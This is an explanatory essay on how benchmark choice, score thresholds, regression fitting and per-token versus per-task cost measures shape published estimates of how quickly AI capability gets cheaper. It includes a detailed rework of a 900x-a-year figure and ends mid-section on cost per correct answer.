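# How benchmark choice distorts estimates of how quickly AI capability gets cheaper

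## What it means for a capability to get cheaper

Companies have sold access to large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, since OpenAI fully released GPT-3 in November 2021. The cost of getting an answer of a given quality has fallen fast since then. Published estimates of the speed, from researchers, investors and economists, range from under 2 times cheaper a year to 900 times cheaper a year.

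Much of that spread comes from decisions each analyst makes before looking at any price: which test to use as the measure of quality, which score to hold fixed, what to count as cost, and which months to cover.

### Tokens, benchmarks and thresholds

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that each cover a short word or part of a longer one. Developers set a price per token, quoted per million tokens, that is usually higher for output (the text the model writes) than for input (the text it reads). On July 9, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and records their prices, listed GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of three new OpenAI models, at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Analysts usually blend the two prices into one, but they weight them differently. A plain average gives $3.50 for Luna. In its 2025 study of prices, the research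 group Epoch AI counted input three times as heavily as output, which would give $2.25. The choice of weights changes the blended price a good deal but its rate of decline much less, as long as developers keep roughly the same ratio between input and output prices.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at the level of a doctoral student, and the score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. An analyst fixes a score threshold, such as 75% on GPQA Diamond, and tracks the price of reaching it.

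The cost per task is the number of tokens a model uses to attempt one such question times the price per token. At Luna's July 9 prices, an attempt at a hypothetical question of 200 tokens with an answer of 300 cost $0.0002 for input and $0.0018 for output, or $0.002 in total. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on July 30 (Willison, 2026), which reduced the cost of the same attempt to $0.0004.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. It was a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of working before it answers and so uses many more tokens. Just under 18 months later, Luna reached the same score for about $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

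### Three quantities that people confuse

"AI is getting cheaper" can mean that the price of using a model that reaches a fixed benchmark score is falling, that a quality-adjusted price index is falling, or that developers need less computation to train a model to a fixed score. These quantities change at different rates, so a rate measured for one does not apply to the others.

The GPQA Diamond example concerns the price of using a model at a fixed score. Each month, an analyst looks for the cheapest model that reaches the threshold. The price can be measured per token or per task, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives a case from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. To score about 27%, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million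 in December 2025. Token use fell more than eightfold but cost fell only about threefold, which means that GPT-5.2's tokens were roughly three times as expensive. An analyst who compared only prices per token would have recorded a price increase.

The cost of reaching a score also differs from the cost of a correct answer. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about analog circuits, includes questions on which both models from before 2026 and models from July 2026 onward earned full marks. The median cost of a full-mark answer to these questions was 5.2 cents for the older models and 3.9 cents for the recent ones, a fall of only a quarter. Within each question the cost rose, because answers lengthened faster than tokens got cheaper; the median fell because cheaper models now get these questions right. Yet the cost of reaching a given total score dropped sharply, because a cheap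 model can now reach a score that once took an expensive one, even if neither model's answers are getting much cheaper.

The best available model can become more expensive to use even while the price of a fixed score falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) estimated that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year while the cost of any given score fell.

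A quality-adjusted price index estimates what buyers would pay over time for the same measured quality. It covers the range of models on sale, while a threshold study tracks the cheapest model that reaches a set score. Suppose a model that scores 50 on some scale sells for $10. A year later it still sells for $10, and so does a new model that scores 70. If 20 extra points double the price elsewhere on the market, then $10 for a score of 70 corresponds to $5 for a score of 50. The quality-adjusted price has halved, although no model's price has changed.

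The actual market works much like this. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models. Between February 2024 and October 2026, the quality-adjusted price fell by about 70% a year because new models entered the market. The posted prices of models already on sale, weighted by tokens, did not fall. Cuts like Luna's do happen, but for models with private weights, the posted price changed in only 4.8% of the monthly observations. Buyers switched models instead, and a leading model lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of text, so they probably react faster than large companies with negotiated contracts.

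Training-compute efficiency is how much less computation is needed each year to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Developers do this computation before a model goes on sale, and they count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Prices can fall without any gain in training-compute efficiency. *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), a post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, lists likely causes of falling prices, including three that don't reduce the computation used in training: cheaper chips, storing a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of the once-normal 16, and competition among the companies that host openly available models, which reduces their profit margins.

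One of Appenzeller's causes lowers the cost of running a model but raises the cost of training it. By 2024 a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) could outperform a 175-billion-parameter model from three years earlier, largely because developers had trained it on far more text than the theory of the time recommended. A small model is cheap to run, but training computation grows with the amount of text as well as the size of the model, so part of that saving comes from spending more on training than a model of that size would otherwise need.

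### Converting one rate into another

Authors report the speed of price declines in different units, which makes their results look further apart or closer together than they are. Suppose a price falls from P₀ to P₁ over T years.

- The annual change in natural logs is g = ln(P₀/P₁) / T.
- The decline factor, how many times cheaper something becomes in one year, is D = e^g, which is the same as (P₀/P₁)^(1/T). A decline factor of 10x a year means a tenth of the price after a year.
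- The halving time in months is 12 × 0.693 / g, since 0.693 is the natural log of 2.

Roodman and Bye put the fall in the price of a fixed score at 47% a quarter. After one quarter 53% of the price remains, and after four quarters 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53, or about 0.079, remains. The decline factor is 1/(0.53^4), about 13x a year, and the price halves every 3.3 months. (Adding 47% four times would give a fall of 188%, which is impossible.)

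Economists prefer to measure price changes in logs because log changes add up over time, unlike percentage changes. The main index in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) falls by 0.51 a year in logs, which is a decline factor of about 1.7x (e^0.51). The price therefore drops by 40% a year, not 51%, and halves every 16 months. Logs and percentages nearly agree for small changes, so a log fall of 0.07 is a fall of about 7%, but the gap widens as the changes get larger.

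Decline factors also exaggerate differences between fast rates. A price that falls 900x a year is falling about three times as fast as one that falls 9x, not a hundred times as fast. The natural logs of the factors are 6.8 and 2.2, so the first price halves every 1.2 months and the second every 3.8 months.

Converting a short episode into an annual rate needs more care. The price fell 725-fold on GPQA Diamond in about a year and a half, or roughly 80x a year, and threefold on FrontierMath in eight months, or about 5x a year. A price that drops tenfold in four months has an annual decline factor of 1,000x, but that figure describes a full year only if the price keeps falling at the same pace for the other eight months.

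### The headline estimates

The popular figure of tenfold a year goes back to Appenzeller's post. He took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42. In November 2021 only GPT-3 could do so, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, did it for $0.06, a thousandfold fall, or 10x a year. The price of a score of 83, which GPT-4 was the first to reach in March 2023, fell about 62-fold by November 2024, or about 12x a year.

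The tenfold rate rests on two scores from one test, MMLU, and on models from three developers. Appenzeller acknowledged that developers may have trained models on MMLU, deliberately or not, and that he may have missed cheaper models. The rate also leaves out improvement at the low threshold. Llama 3.2 3B scored 64 on MMLU in Epoch AI's data, so a buyer in 2024 got a much better model than the one that set the threshold.

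The table lists his estimate alongside the later ones. For estimates published as a percentage or a log change, the decline factor and halving time are calculated with the formulas above.

| Estimate | Period | Held fixed | Unit of cost | Decline factor per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Nov 2021 to Nov 2024 | MMLU score of 42, and of 83 | Price per token | About 10x | 3.6 months |
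| Epoch AI, 2025 study | Nov 2021 to Feb 2025 | Scores that earlier models had set on six benchmarks | Price per token | 9x to 900x, median 50x | 3.8 to 1.2 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | Score on GPQA Diamond, a mathematics test and a programming test, each taken separately | Cost of running the whole benchmark | 5x to 10x | 5.2 to 3.6 months |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023 to 2026 | Scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games | Cost per task | 13x (47% a quarter) | 3.3 months |
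| Zhang and colleagues | Feb 2024 to Oct 2026 | Quality, on a scale built from many benchmarks | Price per token | About 3.3x (70% a year) | 6.9 months |
| Zhu | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | Quality, on a scale built from 64 benchmarks | Price per token | 1.4x to 2.4x (0.34 to 0.89 in logs) | 24 to 9 months |

The full account behind the 13x figure is Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, which Roodman wrote with Emberson.

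The rows contradict one another less than their numbers suggest. Appenzeller's data stop in November 2024 and Zhu's index starts in January 2025, so the two estimates have no month in common. The top four estimates in the table concern the cheapest or most cost-effective way to reach a score, while the bottom two concern the market as a whole. One cheap new model can sharply reduce the lowest price at a score but barely move an average over hundreds of models.

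Benchmarks bring their own problems. Saturation occurs when scores are so close to a benchmark's highest attainable score that it no longer separates models. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark questions or close copies of them. Task selection is the choice of which tasks, at which difficulty, represent "capability" in an estimate.

### Why forecasters and lawmakers use the rates

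Forecasters want to know when a model will do a job for less than a person's wage, which depends directly on the price of using a model at a fixed score. To project how capable future models will be, they also need to know how quickly developers learn to do more with the same computation. The subject matters to lawmakers because of compute thresholds, the amounts of training computation above which a law's duties apply. If developers need less computation each year to reach a given capability, more capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, connects such thresholds with prices. MIRI cites a fall of about 73x a year in the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, and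 argues that when models are cheap to use, developers can cheaply generate worked reasoning on which to train further models. The 73x rate is for using models, so applying it to a forecast of training computation would overstate the pace unless training had become cheaper just as quickly.

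## Fitting a rate to the cheapest model at a fixed score

The tenfold rate and the 900-fold rate come from the same basic method, tracking the lowest price at a fixed score. Epoch AI's March 2025 study is the best place to see how the method behaves, because Epoch published the prices behind every rate and anyone can recalculate the rates in a spreadsheet.

### The procedure

The study uses six benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, two sets of math problems (MATH-500 and the harder MATH level 5), the HumanEval coding tasks, and Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena has people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one, then converts the votes into a rating instead of a percentage.

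For each benchmark, the analysts did the following:

1. They sorted the models by release date. Whenever a model beat every earlier model, its score became a score threshold. GPT-4 set one on GPQA Diamond at 33%, GPT-4 Turbo at 50%, GPT-4o at 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 56%.
2. For each threshold, they went through the models in date order and kept a model only if it scored at or above the threshold and cost less than all earlier models that did. A later price cut counted as a new entry, dated to the day of the cut.
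3. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the kept prices against time, and converted its slope into a decline factor.
4. They threw out any series with fewer than four entries.

A straight line through log prices means the price falls by the same percentage every month. The analysts also tried a straight line through the dollar prices, which fitted much worse.

Because of step 2, each rate depends on very few models. The study uses 36 separate prices, and most of its series contain between four and seven. The prices came from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI's records. The analysts used the developer's price where the developer sold access to its model, and otherwise the median across the companies hosting it. They left out reasoning models, whose long answers make a price per token misleading, and checked on a subset of the data that cost per task had fallen at a broadly similar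 speed.

Most of the scores came from Artificial Analysis, and the analysts filled gaps with their own tests, a public results website or the developer's figures. Nobody had a GPQA Diamond score for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, so the analysts assumed it matched the June 2023 version's. That assumption sets the 33% threshold used in the study's best-known example, a 40x annual fall in the price of matching GPT-4's performance on science questions.

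### The range of results

The published table contains 21 series, with rates from 9x to 900x a year and a median of 50x. The 900x series is GPQA Diamond at GPT-4o's score of 53%. Refitting all 21 series from the published prices gives a median of about 47x a year, which comes from the same benchmark at a score three points lower, GPT-4 Turbo's 50%.

The analysts noticed that the fastest series all started after January 2024. When they dropped every entry from before 2024, the median rose from 50x to 200x. They concluded that price declines had recently sped up, but said it was less clear whether the fastest ones would last. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes the result only as a fall of more than 10x.

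The jump to 200x could reflect an acceleration, but dropping entries from a short series can also greatly raise or lower its rate. At GPT-4's rating on Chatbot Arena, the six entries from March 2023 to October 2024 give about 75x a year, and the four from 2024 give roughly 800x. At GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, dropping the entries before 2024 lowers the rate from 43x to 25x, because the price had nearly stopped falling by the middle of 2024.

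*How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a LessWrong post, plots the lowest price at several levels of MMLU and finds that the trends do not look linear around May 2024. It suggests that cheap open models may have forced down the prices of later proprietary models. If so, prices dropped once that spring, and a line that starts in those months counts the one-time drop as part of the annual rate.

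### Reworking the 900x figure

Four models make up the 900x series. The last column gives the price on the fitted line at each date.

| Model | Release date | GPQA Diamond score | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 53% | $7.50 | $11.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | 56% | $6.00 | $5.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 24, 2024 | 61% | $2.19 | $0.93 |
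| Phi 4 | December 13, 2024 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.21 |

The natural logs of the four prices are 2.01, 1.79, 0.78 and −2.12. A least-squares line through them falls by 6.78 a year, so the fitted price falls by a factor of e^6.78, or about 880, each year. The study rounds this to 900x.

The fitted line misses the September price by more than a factor of two. The price fell 3.4-fold over the first 134 days and 18-fold over the next 80. The first three models alone give a decline of 31x a year, although the study's minimum of four entries would have excluded that figure. So most of the estimated speed of the decline comes from one model, Microsoft Research's Phi 4.

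A slope fitted to only four points is also very uncertain. The usual regression formula gives a 90% confidence interval from about 6x a year to more than 100,000x. This interval is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes independent errors and a series of record-low prices violates that assumption. It is still wide enough to show that the first digit of "900x" has little meaning and the second has none.

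Without Phi 4, the rule would select DeepSeek-V3, at $0.48 on December 26, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.18 on February 5, 2025. Fitting the resulting five prices gives a rate of about 150x a year, with a 90% interval from 47x to 485x. The two remaining models in the table that came out after Gemini 1.5 Pro and scored at least 53% are an October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $6.00 and a November version of GPT-4o at $4.38. The rule excludes both because they cost more than Gemini 1.5 Pro's $2.19.

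Removing one model changes the decline factor sixfold, but it lengthens the halving time only from 1.2 months to 1.7. The price of GPT-4o's score fell very fast by either estimate.

The fitted rate also depends on how the series ends. The rule adds a point only when a model sets a new record-low price, so the fit leaves out any time after the last record. No model undercut Phi 4 at this score between December 13 and February 5, the last date in the data. Adding a point for Phi 4's price of $0.12 on February 5 lowers the rate from 880x to about 570x.

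Here are the four GPQA Diamond thresholds, each refitted with and without Phi 4.

| Score held fixed | Model that set it | Decline factor with Phi 4 | Decline factor without Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4 | 43x | 75x |
| 50% | GPT-4 Turbo | 47x | 34x |
| 53% | GPT-4o | 880x | 150x |
| 56% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 240x (Phi 4 scored too low to qualify) | 240x |

Raising the score threshold from 50% to 53% excludes GPT-4 Turbo, which cost $15 in November 2023. The fit then starts six months later, so Phi 4's price drop comes after seven months instead of thirteen, and the estimated annual rate of price decline is almost twenty times as high. At a 33% threshold, Phi 4 lowers the estimated rate, because Gemini 1.5 Flash had already reached that score for $0.13 in May 2024 and Phi 4 cost $0.12 seven months later.

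The Chatbot Arena comparison starts from the same model on the same day. Phi 4 does not qualify at GPT-4o's rating there, and the refitted rate is about 170x, close to the 150x on GPQA Diamond without Phi 4.

### What Phi 4 does to the rest of the study

Phi 4 is the last entry in nine of the 21 series: three on GPQA Diamond, three on MATH level 5, two on MATH-500 and one on HumanEval. Removing it from all nine raises five of the rates, because Phi 4 was only slightly cheaper than the model before it and had lengthened the series. Two rates fall, and the other two series drop out because each has only three entries left.

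One of those two shows why the study needs a minimum. The cheapest model that matched GPT-4o on MATH-500 cost $7.50 in May 2024, $0.26 in July and $0.13 in September. A line fitted to those three prices gives a price drop of about 60,000x a year.

Across the whole study, removing Phi 4 lowers the highest rate from 880x to about 290x but the median only from 47x to 37x. Epoch AI acknowledges that its data may miss some cheap models, but argues that this is unlikely to alter the trends much because the cheapest models at a given performance level tend to be well known. This argument is reasonable for the median but less convincing for the highest rates, where adding or removing one model can change the estimate severalfold.

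Whether Phi 4 belongs in these series depends on what the scores are meant to measure. It matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond at 53%, and it beat GPT-4 Turbo both there and on MATH level 5, where it scored 65% to GPT-4 Turbo's 36%. But on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers side by side, it rated above the original GPT-4 (1186) and below GPT-4 Turbo (1256), which is lower than its benchmark scores would predict.

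The developer's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. It describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained with a focus on reasoning. About 40% of the tokens in its main training run were synthetic, meaning that language models had written the text, often by turning passages from web pages, books and code into exercises and worked discussions. The run made nearly 14 passes through this material. The team also collected tens of millions of real problems and solutions, many from public websites.

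A model trained this way should do well on exams, but the team reports that Phi 4 does worse on other tests. It scored 63 against GPT-4o's 85 on a test of following precise instructions, and 3 against 39 on a test of obscure facts. On the team's private benchmark, for which staff wrote original questions, it scored 56 and GPT-4o scored 72.

None of this shows that Phi 4's exam scores were inflated. Before training, the team deleted text that shared long runs of words with questions from 20 benchmarks, including GPQA, but it acknowledges that the filter can miss contamination from rephrased questions. It also tested the model on the 78 questions of the November 2024 American Mathematics Competitions. The questions from these school contests became public on or after November 6, after the team had collected all the training data. Maginative's news article *Phi-4* reports average scores of 91.8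 out of 150 for Phi 4 and 89.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The team chose the training settings before it looked at those results. When it picked the final model, it had seen the scores of two other candidates, all above 89, but it says it chose on other grounds. The contest is good evidence that Phi 4's mathematical ability is real. It covers no physics, chemistry or biology, so it is less direct evidence about GPQA Diamond. For that benchmark, Abdin and colleagues rely on the fact that experts wrote the questions themselves and did not take them from the web.

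If all of Phi 4's scores are genuine, the price of answering exam questions as well as GPT-4o fell about 60-fold in seven months, but the price of a general substitute for GPT-4o did not fall that much, at least judging by votes on Chatbot Arena.

### Lucky scores

When a series includes only models above a threshold, a small difference in score can decide whether a model is included. Phi 4 scored 53%, the minimum for the 53% series. On an exam of 198 questions, the length of GPQA Diamond, two more wrong answers would have lowered its score to 52% and excluded it.

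Using another laboratory's benchmark run would have changed the result. Microsoft measured Phi 4 at 56.1% and GPT-4o at 50.6%, while Epoch AI's table lists both at 53%. With Microsoft's figure for Phi 4, the study would also have included that model in the 56% series. Phi 4 appeared earlier and cost less than DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it would have displaced both, leaving only three entries, too few for the study to keep the series.

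A score's random error is smaller on benchmarks with more questions. If a model has probability p of answering each of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score near 75% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the standard error is about 3 percentage points.

An error of 3 points in a single model's score is a nuisance, but it averages out. It does not average out under the cheapest-model rule, because selecting the cheapest model on sale that reaches a fixed score favours models that scored high by luck.

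A cheap model whose true score is 72% has about a 17% chance of reaching a 75% threshold in one run, which requires getting 149 of the 198 questions right. If 20 such models are tested and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one scores 75% or higher is 1 − 0.826^20, or about 98%. The analyst then dates the arrival of cheap 75% performance to the release of a model whose true score is only 72%. If all 20 models had a true score of 69%, the chance that at least one reached the threshold would still be about one half.

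The 98% figure assumes that the models' errors are independent. But all the models answer the same questions, and a set that happens to suit one model probably suits others with similar training. If the errors of all 20 models were perfectly correlated, the chance would fall back to 17%.

Comparing two sets of scores for the same models can separate the two kinds of luck. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI both tested the same 33 models on GPQA Diamond. Their scores differed by 2.9 points on average, and neither organization's scores were consistently higher. Since the questions were the same, the gap can only come from randomness in the models' answers and from differences in prompting and scoring. It implies a random error of about 2.5 points in each score. This error is probably close to independent across models. Even if it is the only error, the chance that at least one of 20 models with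 a true score of 72% scores at least 75% is about 91%.

Luck can also delay the date on which a cheap model reaches the threshold. The threshold is itself a record score, and record scores are more likely than ordinary ones to be inflated by luck, so it may be slightly too high. This partly offsets the effect of cheap models reaching the threshold by luck. But only one model sets the threshold, while many cheap models are tested against it, so a lucky pass becomes more likely as more models come out.

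One remedy is to do without the threshold. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a single equation to all the models on a benchmark at once:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

Here the price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and β₂ gives the rate of decline. A model at 52% still counts in this equation, and a 3-point error shifts its data point slightly instead of adding or removing it. The GPQA Diamond data has 138 prices from 93 models. The main version drops any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. Including those models cuts the rate of decline almost in half, so looking only at the best deals accounts for part of the speed even here.

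They give several reasons why their estimate of 5x to 10x a year is so far below Epoch AI's range. One is that their data start in April 2024 and so miss the first phase of the market. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which dropping the early data raised the median fourfold. The larger number of models and the use of whole-benchmark costs are more plausible reasons. They also report that they could not get a good fit for models scoring between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond, the band where the 900x series begins. Prices in that band dropped suddenly, while prices of openly available models did not. They suspect the drop came more from competition than from technical progress.

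### Checking a published rate

An analyst should first count the models behind a published decline factor and, if there are fewer than about ten, refit the rate with each one removed in turn. If the rate stays within a factor of two, as it does for GPQA Diamond at 50% without Phi 4 (47x against 34x), it reflects a trend. A fall from 880x to 150x means the original rate reflected one product launch, which the analyst should name.

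Another check is to refit the rate with the series starting a few months later and ending a few months earlier, and with the lowest price on the last day of the data added even if nobody set a record that day. This is impossible when a paper reports only a rate, so a rate without its underlying prices deserves less weight, however many benchmarks it covers.

Checking the scores requires new benchmark runs. Any cheap model that scores within about 5 points of the threshold should be run several times, and its average score should decide whether it qualifies. Averaging four runs halves the random error from 2.5 points to about 1.25. In the example of 20 models that truly score 72%, this cuts the chance that at least one appears to reach 75% from 91% to about 15%. These reruns cost little. One pass through GPQA Diamond with GPT-5.6 Luna cost about eight cents in the summer of 2026, at $0.0004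 a question. Rerunning the record-setting model costs far more, but there is only one such model per threshold.

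## Counting cost per token or per task

Epoch AI's 2025 rates use prices per token and leave out reasoning models. Most leading models now reason before they answer, and the number of tokens they use differs so much that a buyer can no longer tell from the price per token what an answer costs.

Cost per task can rise while the price per token falls. Suppose a model's output costs $10 per million tokens and its successor's costs $2, but a typical answer grows from 500 tokens to 5,000. Each token then costs a fifth as much, but each answer costs $0.010 instead of $0.005.

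### Why the benchmark decides which effect wins

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the total cost of running eight models on nine benchmarks. In 55 of 252 comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more to run. According to *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026), a later version of the work found this in roughly one in three of 336 comparisons.

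Comparing Google's Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.2 shows how much relative cost depends on the benchmark. GPT-5.2's listed price (input plus output) was 4.5 times Gemini 3 Flash's. The table gives what each model cost on six of the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash compared with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | $68.70 | $16.50 | 4.2 times cheaper |
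| AIME (a school mathematics contest) | $6.19 | $3.13 | 2.0 times cheaper |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | $253.50 | $176.50 | 1.4 times cheaper |
| GPQA | $9.15 | $11.30 | 1.2 times dearer |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | $51.20 | $162.60 | 3.2 times dearer |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | $35.10 | $219.50 | 6.3 times dearer |

Reasoning tokens, which developers bill as output, cause the reversals. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the costs without charging for those tokens, the number of reversals per benchmark fell from 6.1 to 1.8. On one AIME question about lottery odds, both models answered correctly, but GPT-5.2 used 1,023 output tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 12,335, so Gemini 3 Flash cost about 2.5 times as much despite its lower price per token. On AIME as a whole, Gemini 3 Flash cost half as much as GPT-5.2, so which model is cheaper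 on one question can differ from which is cheaper on the whole benchmark.

Harder tasks usually take more tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding tasks in which a model works through many steps with tools use about 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical reasoning question answered in one reply. The problems that use the most input tokens are also the ones models solve least often. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting work, shows the same pattern among tasks with equal budgets. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reports that a reasoning model uses more tokens when it gets a problem wrong than when it gets the same problem right.

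The first models to reach a score on a hard benchmark therefore spend many tokens on long failed attempts. Later models that solve the same problems more easily use fewer tokens, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) divided the percentage points of accuracy that reasoning adds by the factor by which it increases token use. The returns were high on AIME and programming problems but low on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which mostly test recall. Older models without reasoning already answered many of the questions on those two benchmarks correctly in a few hundred tokens. The rate at which price per token falls will tend to overstate the fall in cost per task on benchmarks like these, and can understate it on very hard ones.

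### Pricing the whole benchmark

Gundlach and colleagues deal with this by pricing a complete run of each benchmark. They recovered old prices from Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis's website from April 2024 to November 2025, and used the cheapest provider's input and output prices for each model. Epoch AI publishes how many tokens each model used in Epoch's benchmark runs. Multiplying those token counts by the prices gives the cost of each run, and each later price change adds another data point.

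They did this for GPQA Diamond, a practice version of AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. They left out price increases, which mostly occurred when a cheap host stopped offering an old model. Leaving these out makes sense for tracking technology, but it also makes the measured fall in price faster.

They then fitted their equation, which relates cost to score and time, separately for each benchmark. The main sample contains only models on the price-and-score frontier, meaning that no earlier model was both cheaper and higher-scoring. Suppose model A costs $1 to run and scores 60%. A later model B that costs $2 and scores 55% is excluded. Model C, which costs $0.50 and scores 50%, is included because it is cheaper than any earlier model.

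The table shows the decline factors per year, with 90% intervals in brackets. "Open-weight" models are ones that anyone can download and run.

| Benchmark | Frontier models | All models | Frontier, open-weight only | All open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8x (2.1 to 6.8) | 4.6x (2.2 to 9.6) | 1.2x (0.6 to 2.4) |
| AIME | 11.7x (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0x (3.7 to 13.2) | 4.7x (1.9 to 11.3) | 2.7x (1.4 to 5.2) |
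| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x (0.7 to 32) | 1.6x (0.4 to 6.9) | Too few models | Too few models |

The SWE-bench Verified estimate comes from 13 data points. Its interval runs from an annual cost increase of about half to an annual 32-fold fall, so it is consistent with no fall. The intervals for GPQA Diamond and AIME overlap widely, so the data do not establish that costs fell faster for AIME's mathematics problems than for GPQA Diamond's science questions.

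Some of the gap between the frontier column and the all-model column comes from the filter itself, which drops a model only if an earlier model beat it. Overpriced models from the start of the period had few predecessors and mostly stay in, while overpriced models from the end drop out, which steepens the trend. Gundlach and colleagues offer a different explanation, that developers of the excluded models were aiming for speed or for abilities the benchmark does not test. Both explanations can be true. Either way, the frontier column better describes a buyer who picks the best deal each month.

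The open-weight columns separate technical progress from competition. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition between hosts should push its price down to near the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues divided the frontier rates for open-weight models, 4.6x on GPQA Diamond and 4.7x on AIME, by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware. That leaves about 3.2x and 3.3x, which they summarise as algorithmic progress of around 3x a year.

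The divisor treats a 30% annual hardware gain as a 30% fall in cost. The title of the cited hardware estimate describes a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which would make the divisor 1.3 and the answer about 3.5x. The choice of sample has a much larger effect. With all open-weight models included, the same adjustment gives 1.9x on AIME but 0.85x on GPQA Diamond, which leaves no technical progress. The 3x figure therefore describes only the best open-weight deals.

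Splitting GPQA Diamond into score bands widens the range again. The cost fell 31x a year in the highest band and 1.7x a year in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of stronger models made more use of distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output) or of designs that activate only part of the model for each token. Top bands also tend to hold few models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues noted in a comment on their earlier LessWrong analysis that its GPQA Diamond band above 70 contained only two points.

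Gundlach and colleagues say they found a slower decline in cost than Epoch AI did because they measured the cost of running whole benchmarks, used a later start date and included more models. The first difference probably explains only part of the gap, since Epoch AI's own check found that cost per task fell about as fast as price per token.

The LessWrong analysis used prices per token throughout, but its estimates depended heavily on the fitting method. For open-weight models, a single regression showed prices falling 3x to 4x a year, while fitting only the cheapest models in each score band gave about 12x. The analysis also found that input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices. Reasoning tokens are output tokens, so a blend that weights input three to one, as Epoch AI's does, will exaggerate the fall for tasks with long answers.

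### The rising cost of record scores

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of record scores rose 3- to 18-fold per year. This cost can rise even as prices fall. If prices fall tenfold but the next improvement in score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

Some of the progress in record scores therefore comes from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, record scores rose by 1.00 logit a year, but frontier models compared at equal cost improved by only 0.68. A model starting at 50% would reach 73% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. The difference was smaller on the other two benchmarks. Record scores rose 12% faster than scores at equal cost on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on AIME. Each record series contains only five to seven models, so these percentages are rough.

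Record scores on long tasks have become expensive. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of extended tasks for AI agents, a full run costs about $285 with Hunyuan hy4 and about $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest pass rate. The cost per solved task is $19 for hy4 and $838 for Astra. These figures imply that hy4 solved about 15 tasks and Astra about 36, so each additional solved task cost roughly $1,400.

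An analyst who holds the score fixed at hy4's level would miss this, while one who follows the best model would conclude that AI is getting more expensive. The fixed-score measure matters to a company with a job that current models already do, and the best-model measure matters to one whose job only the newest model can do.

### Paying for correct answers only

Cost per solved task is a form of the measure that Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define as expected spending per correct answer. If one attempt at a problem costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, a buyer who keeps trying needs 1/R attempts on average, so

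cost-of-pass = C / R.

Their data for AIME 2024 include two reasoning models that differ in both price and success rate:

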